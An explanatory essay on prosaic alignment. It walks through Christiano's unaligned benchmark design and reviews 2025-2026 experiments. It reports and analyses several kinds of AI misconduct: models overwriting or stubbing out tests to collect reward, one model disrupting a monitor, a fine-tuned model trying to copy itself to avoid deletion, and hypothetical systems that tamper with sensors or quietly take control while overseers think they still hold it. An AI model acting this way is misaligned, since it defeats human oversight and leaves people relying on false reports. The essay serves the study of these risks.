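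Christiano used "prosaic" to describe how developers would build an AI, and set no upper limit on how capable it could be. The word later came to describe a style of research as well. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* keeps the assumption that scaling existing techniques far enough will produce AGI. It adds that research based on this assumption is often "relatively concrete and empirical", because researchers can test their proposals on existing systems.

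It was then easy to start using "prosaic" for modest work on current models. In one forum discussion, a commenter wrote that if superintelligence never happens, prosaic alignment is the only kind there is. Another objected that Christiano's research was about achieving prosaic alignment *for* superintelligence, and that "prosaic" had never meant "dumb". The first commenter replied that the techniques could apply to weaker systems too. That is true, but it doesn't follow that weaker systems are the whole problem. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who had worked at MIRI, still used the phrase for the larger problem in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), which drew a long exchange with Yudkowsky.

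The two uses of the term lead to different standards of success. A method that stops a chatbot from giving rude answers is useful prosaic alignment in the later sense. To solve Christiano's problem, it would also have to work on a system whose plans people can't evaluate.

### The premises in late 2026

Developers build the leading AI systems with prosaic methods. They train large neural networks to predict text, much of it written by people, and then train them further with RL. Christiano's list of ingredients included imitation, but he expected RL to be the main route to superhuman performance. Researchers still disagree about whether existing methods are enough for AGI.

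Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that current models get their competence mainly from imitation, whereas future AGI will use a "yet-to-be-invented" form of machine learning, with algorithms more like those of the human brain. If he is right, AGI will rely on scaled-up learning but will not be prosaic in Christiano's sense, because someone must still discover how it works.

Other critics want to rearrange or extend existing methods. *General intelligence requires reward-based pretraining* (2025) reports that language models struggled with simple tasks such as sorting when they had to write in obscure programming languages, although they solved the same tasks easily in Python. The models tested included OpenAI's o1, from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about systems two years newer. The paper proposes to fix the problem by using rewards from the start of training. In Sequoia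 Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. He wants agents that keep learning from experience, and thinks the ideas behind an algorithm he has already developed can fix their tendency to forget. Both proposals might still lead to prosaic AGI, depending on how much novelty the definition allows. Christiano's decision to prepare for it looks much better justified than it did in 2016.

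Christiano also expected that building the systems would not make alignment much more approachable, and this has held up less well. In 2016, nobody could program a system to carry out instructions in natural language, but people now ordinarily use AI this way. Developers got much of the necessary understanding of language from the same training that made the models capable. This removed an obstacle that Christiano had seen no quick way around, although a model could still understand an instruction perfectly and pursue something else.

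Hubinger, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". Experience with larger models had also led him to lower his estimate of the risk that learning to predict text would by itself create a coherent misaligned agent, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

Researchers can now also experiment on real models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes "model organisms", models in which researchers deliberately produce misalignment to study it and test remedies. Christiano expected actual systems to allow this kind of faster research.

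Supervising systems whose work people can't judge remains unsolved. Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that people can still read and understand what models produce, and that many current methods rely on this. Leike reports little progress during 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though his team's supervision research focused on them for much of the year.

Hubinger expects that developers will eventually have to choose a training method without being able to check reliably whether it worked. Soares earlier described a similar difficulty in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, arguing that parts of the design will depend on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. Hubinger would prepare by testing the training method on model organisms, which would help only if they fail in the same ways as the more powerful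 system. Whether they would is close to the old disagreement about whether messy AI can be aligned without a theory of how it thinks.

Low estimates of current risk do not settle that disagreement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". That estimate covers the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025, so it offers little reassurance about the more capable systems Christiano wanted to align.

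## An unaligned benchmark: a powerful learning system and how it fails

Christiano thinks about alignment by taking a specific algorithm, asking how it would cause trouble, and then looking for a safer variant. *An unaligned benchmark* describes one of several designs he uses this way. Somebody could build this design even if it is unsafe, so an aligned AI has to nearly match it to be competitive.

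### The algorithm

Imagine a system that runs a town's waterworks. It can open valves, add chlorine, order repairs and send messages, and it observes the works through gauges, chemical sensors and cameras. In Christiano's design, developers train its parts in parallel:

| Part | Input | Output | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | Past observations and actions | A probability for each possible next observation | Give high probability to what the sensors actually showed |
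| Reward function | A sequence of actions and predicted observations | A score | Match the scores people gave |
| Policy | The situation so far | A probability for each possible next action | Match the best action found by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) |
| Value function | The situation so far | An estimate of future reward | Match the estimate from MCTS |

The generative model is trained to maximize the sum of log p(next observation | everything observed and done so far). If a chlorine alarm sounds, a model that gave the alarm a probability of 0.8 scores log 0.8, or about −0.22, while one that gave it 0.1 scores about −2.30. Christiano notes that this isn't a good way to train such a model, but his argument doesn't depend on the method.

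Suppose water pressure drops in one district. The system chooses its next action as follows:

1. The policy proposes actions, such as opening a reserve valve or sending a repair crew.
2. The generative model samples what the sensors might show after each action, then after a further action, and so on.
3. The reward function scores these imagined futures, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The value function estimates the reward beyond the point where the search stops.
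4. MCTS spends more samples on the promising futures and picks the best first action.
5. Training moves the policy toward that action and the value function toward the search's estimate, so the next search starts from better guesses.

People score the sequences that look most promising to the system, which concentrates their effort on plans it might carry out.

The search comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero had the rules of each game and could simulate moves exactly. Nobody can write down the rules of a town, so Christiano's system has to learn a model, as DeepMind's later system MuZero did. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero without knowing the rules and set a new record across 57 Atari games. Unlike Christiano's generative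 model, MuZero's model predicts only rewards, values and good actions, and its internal states need not correspond to anything in the real environment. A waterworks system built that way would give people no predicted camera footage to check before it acted.

Christiano thought that with very powerful networks, his design could plausibly outcompete humans decisively.

### Plans that only look good

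As the system improves, people stop understanding many of its actions. An engineer may have no idea why a plan closes eleven valves at 3 a.m., and can judge the plan only by the observations the system predicts. Christiano considers two things people could look for in those observations, and thinks neither would work.

People could judge outcomes by whether humans stay in control, which would spare them from deciding now what a good future looks like. But observations show only whether people appear to be in control and feel that they are. A town council might receive regular reports and see its orders acknowledged, without knowing that the reports are false. Real control helps the system produce appealing observations later, so it has a reason to take control while making the council appear to keep it. People could check what happens when the council tries to use its power, but they would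 then have to judge whether the council got what it wanted.

The other option is to score outcomes directly. People would have to evaluate the whole world, far in the future, after many decisions that nobody has made yet. They would also be judging what appears on a screen, and controlling what reaches a sensor is often easier than improving the world.

More search makes this problem worse. Suppose the best honest plan for the waterworks scores 90 out of 100, because pipes still leak sometimes. One plan in a million feeds false readings to the sensors and scores 99. If the system samples *n* plans at random and picks the highest score, the chance that it picks a deceptive plan is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ:

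| Plans sampled | Chance of choosing a deceptive plan |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A developer who tested the system with 100 plans would almost certainly see honest behavior. The system's goals are the same in every row.

MCTS focuses its search on actions that have scored well so far, so it would find the deceptive plan sooner if partial tampering already raised the score. It might never find the plan if the generative model could not predict the effects of tampering. In Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was too inaccurate. The danger therefore grows with both the quality of the model and the amount of search, and competition would push developers to increase both.

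Christiano doubts that people could catch such plans by monitoring actions. Even a human-level AI might arrange for an outside attacker to corrupt a sensor, or put a copy of itself on another server to help organize the tampering. A much simpler system has already produced a misleading camera view by accident. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes how developers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it was holding the ball.

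### Wrong goals behind good behavior

Even with a perfect reward function, many different networks could perform well in training, and some of them would have the wrong goals. Christiano expects the policy and value function to start with "a complicated soup of heuristics" that correlate with good performance. At the waterworks, these might include keeping pressure high, avoiding complaints and keeping the control computer running. As the networks become more capable, they begin to reason backward from these heuristics to the actions that would satisfy them.

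Further training rewards the system for showing a more precise understanding of what people want. Its goals may move closer to theirs, or it may keep its own goals and learn that it can achieve them only with human approval. For example, a system that values high pressure for its own sake might still reduce the pressure when engineers ask, because engineers replace systems that refuse. Christiano expects some of both, so the system would end up with somewhat wrong goals and a separate reason to appear helpful.

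The system would behave well only while approval served those goals. Distributional shift could end that, for example if an attacker fed the system strange inputs, or if AI systems changed the world so much that it no longer resembled their training. Many systems might share the flaw and fail at the same time. Christiano compares the result to a conflict between people and the AI they built, and warns that people might be unable to recover.

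In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano sees one reason for hope in the fact that training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence by pleasing people. But if its understanding of the goal were still imperfect, a little more influence-seeking might improve its score as much as a little more understanding. He thought influence-seeking could plausibly appear by default, but did not know how often.

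### Outcomes the reward function misjudges

Christiano also describes a failure between these two. A learned reward function might match human judgment throughout training and still give very high scores to some terrible outcomes that were not in its training data. Image classifiers make similar mistakes when someone alters a picture in a carefully chosen way.

The system needs a lot of control over its observations, and so over its surroundings, to reach the strangest inputs. The errors it can exploit therefore disproportionately require it to gain power first. If a meaningless pattern on the waterworks cameras happened to score 1,000, the system would have a reason to seize the cameras and keep showing the pattern.

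Developers can ask people to score such a pattern and add the score to the training data. Christiano thinks this may be enough unless the reward function is very hard to fix. If it is, developers might instead make the cameras harder to tamper with. They could eventually train a system whose only way to control its observations is to overpower the developers.

### "Outer" and "inner" alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms researchers now use for these problems. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means matching the learned system's goal to that objective. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to seek either doors or red things,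 and its training score would be the same. If the doors are later blue, an agent that learned to seek red things will skillfully find red objects instead of doors.

Plans that fool the sensors are an outer alignment failure, because they score well on the objective people chose. Wrong goals in the policy and value function are an inner alignment failure, but only loosely, because Hubinger and colleagues use that term for networks that themselves search for good options, whereas developers build the search into Christiano's system by hand. A reward function that misjudges new outcomes is harder to classify, because it is a bad objective but goes wrong through distributional shift, as learned goals do.

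*What failure looks like* extends both problems to society as a whole. In one half, institutions get better at whatever they can measure, for example by reducing reported crimes instead of preventing crime, and human influence fades without an obvious turning point. In the other half, influence-seeking systems behave well until a shock such as a war makes recovery impossible.

### The proposed repair

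Christiano's safer version keeps the search but uses amplification to train the generative model and the reward function, so that a person with many AI assistants does the judging. At the waterworks, one assistant might check why the model predicts a normal chlorine reading while another looks for tampering.

Developers also train the system to avoid bad behavior on every input, including inputs far from its training data. They might search for inputs that make it misbehave, prove limits on what it can do, or inspect its internal workings. All these techniques looked very difficult to Christiano, but he had seen no convincing reason why they must fail.

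The plan would have to meet these conditions:

| Part of the plan | To be competitive | To be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The model and reward function are about as good as directly trained ones, at little extra cost | The person and assistants do not behave badly themselves and can recognize bad behavior in the system |
| Worst-case training | The system loses little ability | It eliminates bad behavior, even on unfamiliar inputs |
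| A definition of "bad" | Avoiding bad behavior does not make tasks much harder | Avoiding it is enough to prevent catastrophe |

Christiano had no definition of "bad" yet. His leading candidate was "incorrigible", meaning that the system resists correction.

He later concluded that amplification limits how capable a model can become, because a person who splits up questions with assistants may not be able to reach some of what a powerful model has learned. That led him to imitative generalization, in which a model searches for written background knowledge that helps people make better judgments. When a reader asked whether iterated amplification was still current, he called it a plausible method that he had never fully worked out. He added that imitative generalization didn't cover every case either, and that he was turning to the hardest cases.

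The result was *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its example, a vault that protects a diamond, has almost the same design as the benchmark. An AI predicts what a camera will show, and a search picks the plan whose footage people like best. Since the AI can predict footage from a camera that a thief has tampered with, it must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to train a "reporter" to reveal this.

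They first consider training the reporter on simple cases where people know the right answers. It might learn to translate what the AI knows into human terms, or to say what a person watching the footage would believe. Both would score the same in training, but only the first would report tampering that no person could see. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC said it could still describe a case in which each strategy it had considered would fail.

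### What alignment would cost

Wei Dai had earlier doubted that an aligned AI could keep up with an unaligned one. Dai argued that human values are complicated, so a system that serves them will take more resources to design, maintain and secure than one with a simple goal. A human controller at the center of an AI also gives attackers another target.

Christiano answered that he expected alignment to take extra work. He wanted a general method for turning whatever AI a research program produces into an aligned one, with the extra work growing more slowly than the program itself. If the extra work grew with the square root of the original effort, a project of 100 person-years would need 10 more (10%), and a project of 10,000 would need 100 more (1%).

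Dai pointed out that methods for aligning two techniques separately might fail once someone combined the techniques. Christiano planned to work on individual techniques first and then on the combinations people were likely to use. He expected this to succeed in many cases but conceded that some interactions would create new problems. Since developers constantly combine techniques, his general method might always lag behind the newest combinations.

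Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) adopted a similar but stricter standard in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They want alignment to be "economical", with no drawbacks in cost or performance compared with other ways of training agents, while Christiano asks for "nearly as good". They also assume that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behavior. For tasks too complex for people to judge unaided, they would train agents to help people evaluate the next agent. Christiano later said this approach could allow more capable systems than amplification, because people judge consequences after the fact, but a group of weaker agents would then have to keep a stronger one in check.

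*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into the resources needed to train a system and how well the trained system performs. It rates each proposal on both, as well as on outer and inner alignment.

### Later designs of the same kind

*An unaligned benchmark* drew no comments on the Alignment Forum, but other researchers also started from a specific design and asked how it would fail. Steven Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) describes a system with a world model, a planner, a value function and a reward calculator. Byrnes expects the system to keep learning while in use, so its goals could change years after release. The value function may also generalize incorrectly from correct rewards. For example, if developers punish the lies they detect, the system might learn either to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught.

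A commenter on *My AGI Threat Model* doubted that continual learning was necessary, since GPT-3 could already pick up new ideas within a conversation without further training.

Ngo and colleagues assume a setup closer to current practice, in which developers fine-tune a large pretrained model with RL from human feedback. They expect a model that understands its own training to misbehave only when it predicts that nobody will notice. Punishing the misbehavior people catch could then teach it to be subtler. They also note that when a planner's reward model is biased, a better model of the world can lead to worse behavior, because the planner pursues the wrong goal more competently.

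In most of today's language models, a single network writes out its reasoning and acts, without Christiano's separate generative model and tree search. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes three common sources of reward: human feedback, feedback from other AI systems, and automatic checks of answers in fields such as math and coding. *SimHack* (2026), for example, gave models 992 programming problems and let them overwrite the tests that determined their reward. These tests serve the same purpose as the waterworks sensors, and changing them can be easier than solving the problem.

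### Experiments on reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers assign it. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used RL to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks with exploitable tests, without telling the models about the flaws. Both learned to cheat, and one trick was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Telling the models that cheating was evil reduced it only briefly. The models also cheated more than before on some new tasks, though they often gave up after one attempt.

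This is good evidence for Christiano's first prediction, that a system optimized for an imperfect measure finds ways to satisfy it without doing the job. Better training may not fix this. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that RL did not correct such failures in simple simulated worlds.

The evidence on wider goals is mixed. Yudelson and Ivanov ran six tests for behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Before and after training, both models scored about zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor. They report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found strong misalignment on the same tests after training a model on real coding tasks from the company's own RL. The Anthropic team had first fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents describing the hacks. A reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute found some misalignment,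 but inconsistently and at low rates. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the documents matter because they may teach a model to see reward hacking as part of a malicious character.

Teaching by example can also spread bad behavior. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 low-stakes tasks, in which an assistant exploits the user's scoring method. One of the fine-tuned models then tried to cheat in 94% of chess games. GPT-4.1 also became more likely to try to copy itself to avoid deletion, even though the researchers had filtered harmful answers out of the data. Training on the coding examples alone did not cause this broader misalignment, which fits Yudelson and Ivanov's result. However, the dialogues were simple, and the models imitated cheating instead of discovering it through RL.

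These experiments show that training on reward hacks can change more than the behavior it rewards, but they don't show that it reliably gives a model the wrong goals. They also don't test Christiano's worst cases, including a system that gains power to exploit errors in a learned reward function and many systems that fail together. None of them shows a model that behaves well for strategic reasons until circumstances change. Yudelson and Ivanov's models instead cheated during training, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so.
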